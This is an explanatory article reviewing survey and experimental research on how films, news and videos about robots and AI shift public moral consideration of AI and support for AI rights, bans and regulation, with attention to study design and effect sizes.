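# How media portrayals shift public support for AI rights and restrictions

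## What is being measured, and how a portrayal could change it

Films, news stories, campaigns and chatbots present artificial intelligence (AI) as, for example, a tool, a threat or a being that feels. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers study whether such portrayals change what people think society owes to AI systems and what it should forbid. AI rights are legal or moral protections that an AI system would hold for its own sake, such as legal standing or protection from cruelty. Restrictions are limits on building or using AI, from safety rules to bans on AI that is smarter than humans or sentient (able to feel, including pleasure and pain).

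A portrayal that wins sympathy for AI does not necessarily weaken support for restricting it, partly because of how the questions measuring these attitudes are worded. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which American adults read about an invented workplace assistant. In one experiment, people who read that the assistant had feelings were more willing to extend fairness to AI than people who read that it had none. They were also more inclined to see AI as harmful and to support bans on advanced AI, although the effect on bans reversed in the next experiment and disappeared in the one after that.

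### Three separate attitudes

Moral consideration is the degree to which people think an entity's interests count for its own sake. A typical item is "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect", which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Support for AI rights is a stronger position, since a person may think it wrong to mistreat a machine and still see no need for a law against it.

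The scholarly debate behind these questions is mainly philosophical and legal. For *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) searched four databases and Google Scholar in 2020 and kept 294 works from 2,692 results, including duplicates. Philosophers and ethicists led 28% of the works, legal scholars 17% and psychologists only 7%. Harris and Anthis found wide agreement that some artificial entities could warrant moral consideration in the future, most often because of sentience or consciousness, but very little data on what ordinary people think.

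Their definition of moral consideration is also broader than the one above. It includes the views of scholars who would protect robots for the sake of human beings, because they think cruelty to a lifelike machine damages the character of the person who commits it. Survey items are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who agrees that "Torturing robots/AIs is wrong" may be thinking of the robot or of the torturer, and a rating on a 7-point scale does not show which.

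Survey items measure support for restrictions of very different strengths. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents rate on a 7-point scale how far they agree that "AI requires regulation", which commits them to little. The standard item on bans is much stronger: "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) averaged answers to that item with answers about banning AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, and the experiments on the invented assistant used a similar three-item index. Such an index therefore partly measures unease about altering human bodies, which has little to do with how people regard chatbots. The answers also don't show why people support a ban. One person may want to ban sentient AI out of fear of it, while another may want the same ban because a machine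 that can feel can also suffer. A portrayal that convinced the second person that AI has feelings would raise both their sympathy for it and their support for the ban.

Trust is the loosest of the three concepts. The 2023 survey measured it with statements such as "I trust chatbots", which leave open whether the respondent trusts a chatbot to be accurate, keep a secret or mean well. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that the works use the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, though only about a tenth are specifically about it. They distinguish trust from acceptance, the willingness to use a system, and point out that trust in an AI tool for medical diagnosis may really be trust in the health service that runs it. Views on regulation can also differ with whom people trust. *The Sentience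 Readiness Index* (2026) cites US survey work in which people who trust the government favour AI regulation, while people who trust AI companies oppose it.

The three attitudes can move in different directions. In national surveys by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York, raw support for a ban on sentient AI rose between 2021 and 2023 while agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell. Researchers from the institute wrote or co-wrote several of the works above, including the review, and they reuse one another's questions. This makes their results easy to compare, but any flaw in a question's wording is repeated in every study that uses it.

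Nearly all of this work measures what people think rather than what they do. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of surveys from 2014 to 2023 and found that 88% of the questions concerned beliefs and judgements, 4% emotions and 7% behaviour. People who report more support for AI rights on a questionnaire may not vote or donate accordingly.

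### Four routes from portrayal to opinion

An emphasis frame is a message that changes opinion by stressing some considerations over others. A reader may believe both that AI could improve cancer screening and that it could put people out of work. When a pollster asks whether the government should slow AI down, the reader relies on whichever belief comes to mind more easily. A news story about layoffs brings job losses to mind, so the reader's answer shifts towards restriction even though they have learned nothing new. If that account is right, the effect should be quick and fairly narrow, because layoffs bear on whether to slow AI down but hardly at all on whether anyone can wrong an AI system. A story with the opposite emphasis should undo much of the change.

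Cultivation works more slowly. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed the idea from studies of television in the 1960s and 1970s. Viewers see the same picture repeated across hundreds of programmes, absorb it without noticing, and rely on it when they judge something outside their own experience. Heavy viewers should therefore come to see the world more as television shows it than light viewers do. Cultivation could plausibly shape views of AI, because until recently few people had dealt with AI directly and because fiction about it has long been lopsided. The word "robot" comes from a play in which robots rebel against humanity. On this theory, no single film should make much difference, so a twenty-minute experiment cannot test it. Researchers have to compare people with different viewing habits or follow the same people for years.

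Transportation is absorption in a story. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave the idea its usual form in 2000. Absorbed readers and viewers picture the scenes, feel with the characters and, because they are occupied with the plot, argue back less than they would when reading an editorial. This makes them more likely to adopt beliefs that fit the story. A film that follows an android who fears being switched off might leave viewers more willing to accept that switching one off could be wrong, while a film that follows people hiding from the android might not. The theory predicts that the most absorbed viewers change most. This is hard to test because researchers can decide who sees a film but not who becomes absorbed in it, and people who already liked robots may become absorbed more easily.

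Mind perception is how far a person attributes thoughts and feelings to an entity. Psychologists often divide it into agency (thinking, planning, self-control) and experience (sensing and feeling). In the proposed explanation, people who see feelings in an AI system extend moral concern to it because they conclude that it can be hurt, while people who see power and independence in it become afraid because they conclude that it could act against them. There is some evidence that the public separates these perceptions. In the 2023 survey, 1,099 US adults rated large language models (the systems behind chatbots) on fourteen capacities. Ratings of "having feelings" and "experiencing emotions" grouped together, ratings of power-seeking, having motivations and setting goals formed a second group, and most of the ratings of reasoning, friendliness and respect for human values formed a third.

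However, a portrayal seldom conveys one of these perceptions without the other, which suggests a second possible explanation of the puzzle. Readers who learned that the invented assistant had feelings also judged it more independent, though the description was about sensation and mood. Pauketat and colleagues suspect that this spillover produced the added sense of threat.

Many things besides a written description can trigger mind perception. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that is not human, as when a driver calls a car stubborn. Humanlike design is the use of features that make an AI system seem human, such as a name, a voice or expressed emotion. These features encourage anthropomorphism even in people who have never seen a film about robots.

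These routes can also operate at once. A film about a suffering android might absorb its audience, persuade them that the android feels, and add to the similar stories they have already seen. Most experiments record only what people saw and what they answered afterwards, so several routes could explain the same result.

### Correlation and experiment

Most research on attitudes to AI cannot show what causes them. Biały and colleagues counted nearly 60% of the works in their review as surveys and only 12.4% as survey experiments. A survey can show a correlation, meaning that people who score high on one question tend to score high (or low) on another. Suppose a survey finds that people who watch many films about killer robots are more afraid of AI. The films may have frightened them, but fearful people may also seek out such films, or a third factor, such as age, may influence both.

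A correlation between two opinions also doesn't show how a message would change them. In the 2023 survey, people who were more cautious about AI development tended to show less concern for how AIs are treated, but a message that raises caution won't necessarily lower that concern. Suppose half the public rates AI's moral claims at 5 and a ban at 3, while the other half rates them at 2 and 6. If a film raises everyone's ratings by half a point on both questions, it increases both sympathy and support for a ban, while the correlation between them stays just as negative. Pauketat and colleagues made the same point about their own results and called for experiments.

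In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to groups, show each group different material, and then ask everyone the same questions. The material is often a vignette, a short invented description that participants read and judge. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, taste in films and everything else, including traits the researchers didn't measure. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance can explain, the material must have caused the difference.

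What an experiment measures depends on its control group. Comparing a machine that has feelings with one that doesn't, as in the experiments on the invented assistant, measures the difference between two portrayals. Part of that difference may come from telling people that the machine has no feelings. Comparing each portrayal with a control group that reads about something unrelated would show how much it changes people's usual views, and the differences would usually be smaller.

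Some researchers question the same people twice. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions on five topics, including responsibility for harm and loss of human control, before and after reading briefing packets whose wording varied in how humanlike it made AI sound. They also wrote freely about AI both times, so that the researchers could check whether they had picked up the packets' language. Measuring each person's change removes much of the noise from initial differences between people. However, participants who see a question again may guess that the researchers expect a new answer, and change their answer as a result. This is called a demand effect, and it is a concern whenever the purpose of the material is easy to see.

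Preregistration means that researchers publish their predictions, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to measure many things and report only the ones that worked. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. With seven independent outcomes and no real effect on any of them, the probability of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Preregistration doesn't fix a badly worded question, but it lets readers see which predictions failed. Pauketat and colleagues preregistered the prediction that a sentient AI would seem more threatening, which held in one experiment and failed in two.

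### The size of an effect

A statistically significant difference can still be tiny, so researchers also report a standardised difference, d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average). If average support for AI rights on a 7-point scale is 4.0 in a control group and 4.3 in a group that watched a film, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d = (4.3 − 4.0) / 1.5 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

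If the answers follow a bell curve and everyone above 4.0 counts as a supporter, half of the control group supports AI rights. The film group's average is 0.2 standard deviations above 4.0, so about 58% of that group supports AI rights.

| Standardised difference (d) | A 50/50 split becomes about |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54/46 |
| 0.2 | 58/42 |
| 0.3 | 62/38 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 |
| 0.8 | 79/21 |

These figures are approximate because real answers come in whole numbers and cluster at certain points. They also depend on the starting point. Where 90% already agree, as they may with a mild statement about regulation, a difference of 0.2 adds only about three points. A small effect is also hard to see in individuals, because a person picked at random from the film group would show more support than one from the control group only about 56% of the time. Researchers need nearly 400 participants in each group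 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

### Who answered

Pollsters can best represent the public with a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, used a probability-based panel. For a quota sample, which is cheaper, researchers recruit volunteers until the proportions by age, sex and other traits match the census. A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach. Dreksler and colleagues found that 18% of the studies in their database used probability samples, 39% used quotas or similar adjustments, and 43% recruited people online without either method.

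The choice of sample matters a good deal in research on AI attitudes. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions in late 2024 to 1,099 adults from commercial panels, balanced to match the census, and to 1,510 adults from Prolific, an online platform that supplies participants for many of the experiments in this field. The answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. In the census-balanced sample 66% supported a ban on sentient AI, against 57% on Prolific, a gap about as large as a small experimental effect. Prolific users also showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. They were more liberal and far more used to the technology, with 64% having held a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29% in the other sample. Neither these differences nor the others measured reliably explained the gap, so reweighting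 the data would not remove it.

An experiment on Prolific can still be sound, because random assignment makes the groups comparable whoever is in them. But its percentages cannot be generalized to the country, and its effect can be only if the public reacts as Prolific users do. Pauketat and colleagues warn advocates that a message may persuade fewer people elsewhere than it does on Prolific, where participants are unusually secular.

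## Surveys that compare what people watch with what they think

The cheapest way to test cultivation is to ask people what they watch and what they think, and researchers have done this repeatedly since 2010. They often report the result as a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when the two answers have no straight-line relationship. If both answers follow bell curves and r is 0.3, about 60% of people with above-average viewing also score above average on the attitude, compared with 50% if r were 0. If r is 0.1, about 53% do. When researchers hold other traits constant, such as age or education, they report a standardised coefficient, β, which can be read in roughly the same way.

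### Robot films and unease about robots

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve films with robots as main characters they had seen. Half the films had mostly friendly robots, as in *Wall-E*, and half had mostly hostile ones, as in *Terminator*. Participants also rated eleven statements from the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which covers discomfort with interacting with robots, with their social influence and with emotion in those interactions. People who had seen more of the films, counting friendly and hostile ones together, had less negative attitudes toward robots (r = −0.28).

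Riek and colleagues recruited 132 of their 287 respondents in June 2010 at a London cinema event, where they were exhibiting a robot that copied facial expressions. Visitors had bought tickets to an undisclosed film and dressed up for it, so they were probably more interested in cinema than most people. The other 155 respondents answered online.

The results for single films are much weaker. Watching a film was correlated with better attitudes only for *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, each with an r of about 0.12, and no film with a hostile portrayal was correlated with worse attitudes. With twelve films tested, one could easily reach significance by chance. Riek and colleagues write that they corrected for this, but the p-value they give for *Wall-E* (0.05) is the uncorrected value. None of the three correlations would pass the Bonferroni correction they mention, which divides the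 5% threshold by the number of tests.

Older people show the same pattern. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, surveyed 379 older adults with an average age of 66 and found that those who recalled more robots from the media were less anxious about robots. According to Mental Floss' *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*, this held even for killer robots like those in the Terminator films, although sympathetic, humanlike robots seemed to ease anxiety most. Penn State, the researchers' university, suggested that the result could help persuade older people to accept robot caregivers. That assumes remembering film robots lowers anxiety, but older people who are at ease with gadgets might just as easily remember more film robots because robots interest them.

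Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, counted good and bad robots separately and found a less positive result. They surveyed 433 adults online, most of them young and well educated, about 25 characters from 16 films and series. Participants said which characters they remembered and how positive or negative they found each one. Based on these ratings, eight characters were clearly good and nine were clearly bad. People who knew more of the bad characters agreed more with statements taken from science-fiction plots, such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans" (β = 0.28). Knowing three more bad robots went with about a quarter of a point more agreement on a 5-point scale. Knowing good robots made no significant difference. Together, all the questions about media and contact with robots explained only about 5% of the variation in answers.

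This conflicts with the London result less than it seems to. Horstmann and Krämer also measured general anxiety about humanlike robots, with statements such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me", and found no significant link between that anxiety and the number of bad robots people knew. People familiar with killer robots seem more likely to expect a revolt, but not much more uneasy about robots in general. Part of the link with expecting a revolt may also come from the questionnaire. Horstmann and Krämer asked their questions in a fixed order and concede that the ones about fictional robots may have influenced later answers. Someone who has just rated Ultron and HAL 9000 has robot revolts in mind when the statement about robots freeing themselves comes up, which is an emphasis effect and doesn't require years of viewing.

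### Whether viewers find the stories realistic

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 US residents in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. Respondents could name several sources of information about AI, and 560 named entertainment while 572 named the news. People who named entertainment were more likely than others to think AI could replace human jobs, with an odds ratio of 1.39 (the odds of agreeing in one group divided by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference). The odds ratio for people who named the news was similar, at 1.45. Naming entertainment was not significantly linked to believing that AI could take over the world, the belief one would most expect people to get from films. Only 228 respondents held that belief.

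Views on AI differed more by how realistic people found its portrayal in entertainment. Among those who found it realistic, 42% said they could have an emotional relationship with an AI or feel affection for one, against 15% of those who found it unrealistic. The first group was also more optimistic about AI's future, and fewer of them thought AI could replace jobs (54% against 69%) or carry out surveillance (45% against 59%). Nader and colleagues suggest that love stories and destructive robots suit fiction, while jobs and privacy are topics for the news. They also say that people who find the portrayals realistic are more likely to believe in an AI takeover, but the difference is 24% against 19%, and a chi-square test on the counts alone gives a p-value of about 0.19.

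The realism result may mean that films persuade viewers who find them realistic, or that people who already think they could love an AI find *Her*, a film about such a relationship, more believable. Either way, the number of films someone has seen is a poor measure of influence, because it doesn't show whether they believed the stories or dismissed them.

### News, science fiction and support for AI over six months

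A survey that questions people only once can't show whether their attitudes changed. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again in September and October. They measured support for AI from 0 to 4 by averaging answers about developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether, with the scores for a ban reversed. They then tested whether people's media habits in spring predicted their support in autumn, holding spring support constant.

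Following technology news predicted a rise in support. People who followed it nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points higher than people who followed it less than a few times a month, a standardised difference of nearly 0.3. Watching science fiction predicted almost no change, 0.02 points for each step on the same four-step frequency scale, with a standard error of 0.03. Brewer and colleagues think the news finding reflects the tone of the coverage. Of the 114 news stories they examined from those months, 55% presented AI as a means of social progress and 33% as a danger that could get out of control. Their explanation agrees with an earlier experiment in which people who read a message about progress supported AI more than people who read one about danger.

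Watching science fiction predicted support only in combination with other habits. Among regular followers of technology news, predicted support was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch the genre. Among fans, it was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues guess that favourable news makes fiction's friendly machines more credible, while people's conversations focus on the frightening ones. These combinations added less than one percentage point to the variation the model explained, so they are better treated as ideas to test than as findings.

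The first interview also included an open question about what comes to mind when people think of AI. About 11% named something from fiction, most often the Terminator films or Skynet, the AI system in them that tries to wipe out humanity. Science fiction viewers were more likely to do this, but people who named a fictional AI were no less supportive of AI than anyone else.

Even the news result may be partly an artefact of measurement error. Three questions measure a person's opinion imperfectly, and people who follow technology news were more favourable to AI from the start. Suppose a news follower and a non-follower both scored 2 in March. The follower's true opinion is probably a little higher than 2 and the non-follower's a little lower, so their September scores would tend to move apart even if neither had changed their mind.

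In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 US adults how often they watched science fiction and how much they supported technologies that don't exist yet, including mind uploading, which would transfer a human mind to a computer, and terraforming, which would make other planets habitable. Support was measured from 0 to 4, and viewing frequency on a four-step scale. Each step up in viewing went with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming. Each step up in following science news went with about 0.4 points more support for each.

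That survey also tested transportation by asking science fiction viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they usually feel. Immersion accounted for nearly all of the link between viewing and support for terraforming, but it didn't predict support for mind uploading. The measure is rough. It covers the genre rather than any one story, and it partly repeats the question about viewing because people who seldom watched science fiction automatically scored 0.

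Mind uploading is the closer of these technologies to sentient AI, and fiction often shows it going badly. Some episodes of *Black Mirror* show uploaded minds being imprisoned or repeatedly electrocuted. Regular viewers of the genre still favour developing the technology more than other people do. This is weak evidence about whether they would want legal protection for an uploaded mind, because someone can want the technology developed without caring how uploaded minds are treated.

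### Science fiction fans and moral consideration

Only one of these studies measured moral consideration directly. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 300 US adults on Prolific and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. They preregistered the study and tested many traits that might predict concern for AI, including identity as a science fiction fan. They measured this identity with four statements such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan".

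Fans attributed more mind to future AIs (β = 0.30) and were less inclined to exclude AIs from considerations such as fairness (β = −0.36). Each extra point on the 7-point fan scale was associated with about 4 more points of perceived mind on a 100-point scale and 0.4 fewer points of moral exclusion on a 7-point scale. These associations are among the largest in this literature. Fan identity was also among the most consistent predictors of support for AI rights policies and of willingness to campaign for them. The sample as a whole was unsympathetic to AIs, with an average exclusion score of 5 out of 7.

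Pauketat and Anthis asked participants to place twelve entities, including refugees, chickens and robots, nearer to or further from the centre of their moral concern. Fans did not have a significantly wider circle of concern overall (β = 0.07), so their extra sympathy seems specific to AI rather than a result of general compassion.

However, people can watch a lot of science fiction without having a fan's identity or enthusiasm. The survey also asked how often people had read or watched material about robots and AI in the past year, but Pauketat and Anthis averaged the answers with those to a question about how often people used such devices. The combined score had modest links with more perceived mind in future AIs (β = 0.19) and less moral exclusion (β = −0.19). Those links could come from watching films, from using a smart speaker, or from both. No result here shows whether exposure to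 AI stories by itself predicts moral consideration.

Pauketat and Anthis added their predictors in stages, and the coefficients for fan identity come from a stage before they controlled for openness to experience or techno-animism, the belief that technological objects have something like a spirit or life of their own. People with that belief may enjoy stories about living machines and also feel concern for real ones.

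### Why fans may differ before they watch anything

People who choose to watch robot films may already differ from people who don't, a problem known as self-selection. Riek and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology.

In Horstmann and Krämer's survey, people who knew more good robots, or watched more reports about real ones, were initially significantly less anxious about humanlike robots (β = −0.16 and −0.14). When Horstmann and Krämer added technical affinity, a measure of how much people like electronic devices, both coefficients shrank, to −0.11 and −0.09, and were no longer significant. The share of variation that the model explained rose from 5% to 17%.

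If a trait correlates with both viewing and an attitude, it produces a correlation between the two equal to the product of its own correlations, even when viewing has no effect. In Horstmann and Krämer's models, technical affinity had a coefficient of 0.39 with experience of robots (mostly through the media) and −0.32 with anxiety. If these are treated as correlations, technical affinity alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.12 between experience and anxiety. To produce the −0.28 found in London, a hidden trait would need correlations of about 0.53 in size with both viewing and attitude, which is high for one trait but not for several combined.

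Statistical controls, unlike random assignment, help only with traits that researchers have thought to measure, and measured well.

The surveys record only the films and robots people remember, and memory is selective. Someone afraid of AI may recall HAL 9000 vividly and forget R2-D2, which would produce the link Horstmann and Krämer found between bad robots and expecting a revolt even if the fear came first. Among older adults, the number of robots a person can name may also reflect a good memory or an active social life, and either could go with lower anxiety.

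### What counts as science fiction

Survey questions about how often people watch science fiction combine stories that should push opinion in opposite directions. If half of all fans mainly watch stories about friendly machines and gain 0.2 points of support for AI, while the other half mainly watch stories about hostile ones and lose 0.2, the average effect is zero. Brewer and colleagues suggest that this mixture of portrayals may explain their null result.

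Films are hard to sort into friendly and hostile. *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* appears among the hostile films in the London study, but Horstmann and Krämer's participants placed its main robot character, David, among the good robots, and Brewer and colleagues cite the film's robots as helpful or even heroic. Viewers also disagree with one another. When Nader and colleagues asked about *Black Mirror*, 26% called its portrayal of AI positive, 26% called it negative and 40% called it mixed.

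Horstmann and Krämer dropped eight characters whose ratings fitted neither group, among them the androids of *Blade Runner* and *Westworld* and Ava from *Ex Machina*. This omission matters most for AI rights, because the stories that raise the question are often about ambiguous characters. Their results therefore leave out characters that might win sympathy and cause alarm at once, as the invented assistant with feelings did in the experiments by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues.

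Comparing heavy and light viewers also misses any influence that has reached everybody. People who never watch science fiction still know roughly what a Terminator is. If decades of such films have made the whole public a little warier of AI, heavy and light viewers would be equally wary, and a survey comparing them would find no effect.

### Surveys from before ChatGPT

Nearly all of this evidence predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People answered the London survey in 2010, the survey of older adults in 2016 or earlier, Horstmann and Krämer's in 2019 or earlier, those by Nader and colleagues and by Brewer and colleagues in 2020, and Pauketat and Anthis's in about 2021. Only the survey on mind uploading and terraforming is more recent, and it didn't ask about AI.

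When the older surveys were done, few people had encountered anything like the machines in films. Only 46 of Horstmann and Krämer's 433 participants had ever had contact with a social robot, and those with more contact with real robots of any kind tended to expect slightly less trouble from them (β = −0.09, just short of significance). People who talk to a chatbot every day can also judge from that experience, so fiction may now influence them less. Alternatively, a film about a machine that feels may seem more plausible to someone whose own chatbot expresses feelings. These surveys can't show which is closer to the truth.

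The link between news and support may also have changed. Brewer and colleagues attributed it to the favourable coverage of 2020, so it should weaken or reverse if coverage becomes more negative. In a survey of 1,000 US adults about the 2024 presidential election, people who followed more news, particularly on television, tended to worry more about AI's role in spreading misinformation. Using tools such as ChatGPT was not linked to that worry.

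## Experiments that show people a film or video

Randomly assigning people to films removes the self-selection that weakens the viewing surveys. Few researchers have done this with films about AI, probably because a feature film takes so much of each participant's time. Those who have used films or shorter videos mostly asked whether viewers would use a robot or felt sorry for one, and hardly any asked about rights or restrictions.

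### Willingness to use a robot

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, tested whether science fiction makes people more willing to accept a technology they have never encountered. They recruited 65 students and dropped nine who missed the second survey or already knew one of the films. Of the remaining 56 students, 29 watched *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the humanlike robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about three journalists and an inventor who is building a time machine. Both films came out in the summer of 2012, run for just under 90 minutes and had the same IMDb score. The students found them equally absorbing (5.18 and 5.21 on a 7-point scale), so a more gripping film can't explain either group's answers.

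Appel and colleagues think an unfamiliar machine is unsettling because people don't know what to expect from it. They think a story gives people a clearer idea of what the machine does, which helps them connect it with their own lives, and that this connection makes them willing to use it. Students therefore answered three sets of questions on 5-point scales right after the film. The first measured how clear an idea they had of robots that help elderly people, with statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". The second measured how well such robots fitted their principles and sense of self, and the third measured whether they would use one for themselves or a relative.

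Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* scored one point higher on clarity (d of about 1.2, a very large difference). Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more personal connection, and each extra point of connection with 0.79 points more willingness to use a robot. Multiplying these gives the film's indirect effect on willingness through clarity and connection, 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.70).

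But the students who had seen the robot film were not significantly more willing to use a robot. Their average was 0.16 points higher, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.65. If the chain contributes +0.30 and the total is 0.16, the film's other influences add up to about −0.14. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clear idea of a technology can also put people off. Someone who can now imagine a machine running an old man's household may dislike the thought. They also concede that the sample may have been too small to detect an overall effect. With 28 people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size d is about 0.75 or more.

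The evidence for this chain is weaker than its confidence interval suggests, because Appel and colleagues randomised only the film. The links from clarity to connection and from connection to willingness are correlations. Students who already liked the idea of robot carers would agree both that using them "is in line with my principles" and that they could imagine using one, whichever film they had seen. *Robot and Frank* also shows a robot doing chores, so being able to name some afterwards is close to a test of whether a student watched it.

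The students answered the same questions online about 16 days later. Clarity was still 0.97 points higher among those who had seen the robot film, the effect along the chain was 0.32, and the overall difference in willingness was 0.12, again not significant. The robot film's viewers therefore kept a clearer idea of what such robots do, but there is no good evidence that the film changed whether they wanted one. Contrary to transportation theory, more absorbed viewers did not respond more strongly, although 56 people are too few to settle that.

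Appel and colleagues did not measure moral consideration, support for AI rights or support for regulation. Their film would have suited questions about the first two, because a key decision in the plot is whether Frank should erase the robot's memory.

Viewers may also discount what they see in a film because they know it is made up. Naneva (2021), in *Attitudes toward robots*, tested this by showing all participants the same six-minute video of robots from a real EU-funded project fetching shopping and helping elderly people. Half the participants read that the video came from a documentary about existing robots, and the other half read that it was science fiction made with remote-controlled props. The d column gives the size of each difference, ignoring its direction.

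| Measure (range) | Told it was fiction | Told it was a documentary | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to using the robots (1–5) | 3.24 | 3.79 | 0.6 |
| Expected to enjoy them (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.72 | 0.4 |
| Anxious about them (1–5) | 2.77 | 2.61 | 0.2 |
| Negative about interacting with robots (6–30) | 16.8 | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative about robots' social influence (4–20) | 14.1 | 12.8 | 0.4 |
| Negative about emotion in dealing with robots (5–25) | 16.4 | 14.3 | 0.5 |

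People who believed the robots were real gave more favourable answers on every measure. After Naneva corrected for the number of tests, only the differences for using the robots, interacting with robots and emotion were significant. The social influence scale is the most relevant to restrictions because it includes the statement "Something bad might happen if robots developed into living beings", but its difference was not significant after the correction. A timed sorting task meant to reveal attitudes people don't state openly showed no difference.

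Of the 230 people who finished the study, Naneva excluded 94, including 70 who spent less than 18 seconds on the page with the description. Naneva chose that cut-off after seeing the data, because the planned rule didn't work when some participants left the page open for up to 52 minutes. The cut-off is reasonable, since few people read 180 words much faster, but the exclusions left 136 people when the plan called for about 300. The experiment also had no group without a label, so it can't show whether calling the robots real raised opinions or calling them fictional lowered them. People told that the robots were props may have seen little point in wanting to use them.

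In a second experiment, Naneva showed people pictures of either fictional robots, such as C-3PO from *Star Wars*, or real ones. The real robots improved scores on the sorting task but not stated attitudes, the reverse of the first result. Together, the two experiments suggest that believing a robot is real can make people more favourable to it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Sympathy for the machine on screen

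In 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released videos in which people kicked its doglike robot Spot and struck its humanlike robot Atlas with a hockey stick to test their balance. Many viewers complained on Twitter about the cruelty. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, used the company's clips in an experiment with 160 people on Prolific. Each person watched one video of either Spot or Atlas, performing normally or under attack, or of a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The videos lasted between 46 seconds and just under three minutes.

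Viewers did not attribute more mind to a robot when someone harmed it on purpose, although earlier studies had found this effect and Küster and colleagues expected it too. They judged Spot most conscious when it was opening a door and nobody was attacking it. But they rated the attacked Atlas as more deserving of compassion, fairness and protection from harm than either the unharmed Atlas (p = 0.002) or the attacked Spot (p = 0.006). Attacking Spot made no significant difference to how much protection people thought it deserved.

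The robot that seemed most conscious did not receive the most protection, which Küster and colleagues take as preliminary evidence that moral concern can arise without any belief that the machine has a mind. But as with the survey items about torturing robots, a high rating may express disapproval of the attacker, here a man with a hockey stick, rather than concern for the robot. The evidence is also thin. About 32 people watched each video, each combination of robot and treatment had a single clip, and the clips of attacks differed from the others in more than the attack.

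Brandt, in *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing how fiction affects views on AI rights. Brandt showed 102 US college students scenes from "White Christmas", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a digital copy of a person's mind has to serve as its owner's household assistant. One group saw only the first four and a half minutes, in which the copy learns what it is. A second group also saw the copy being forced to obey through weeks of sensory deprivation. A third group saw all of this and then the copy at work, about twelve minutes in total.

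Students who saw all three parts felt more sympathy and concern for the character than those who saw only the first, but the two groups' views about sentient AI in general did not differ. Across all groups, agreement that a sentient AI deserves not to be treated cruelly averaged 4.5 on a 6-point scale, and agreement that humans should be able to own one averaged 3.1.

However, every group saw the copy discover its situation, and nobody watched something unrelated. That opening scene may have already changed the students' general views, leaving less for the later scenes to change. Brandt also removed 67 of the original 169 participants because they hadn't finished the survey. If more people gave up during the longer and more distressing version, the groups were no longer alike, and those who stayed may have been more sympathetic.

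### Hopes, fears and killer robots

Küster and colleagues also asked about AI in general. On a 7-point scale of hopes for AI, people who had watched Spot averaged 5.49, those who had watched Atlas 5.31, and those who had watched the Roomba 4.85. The difference between the Spot and Roomba groups had a d of about 0.66, after a video of under three minutes. People who had watched the advanced robots also worried more about AI displacing jobs (p = 0.005). They were somewhat more worried about losing control of AI and about its military use, but neither difference was significant.

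Without a comparison group that saw no robot, we can't tell how far any of the videos moved people from their usual views. Still, the pattern fits the results for the fictional workplace assistant described earlier, whose feelings won it sympathy but sometimes also alarmed people. A video of an impressive machine can make viewers expect both more good and more harm from AI, so its effect on support for restrictions is hard to predict.

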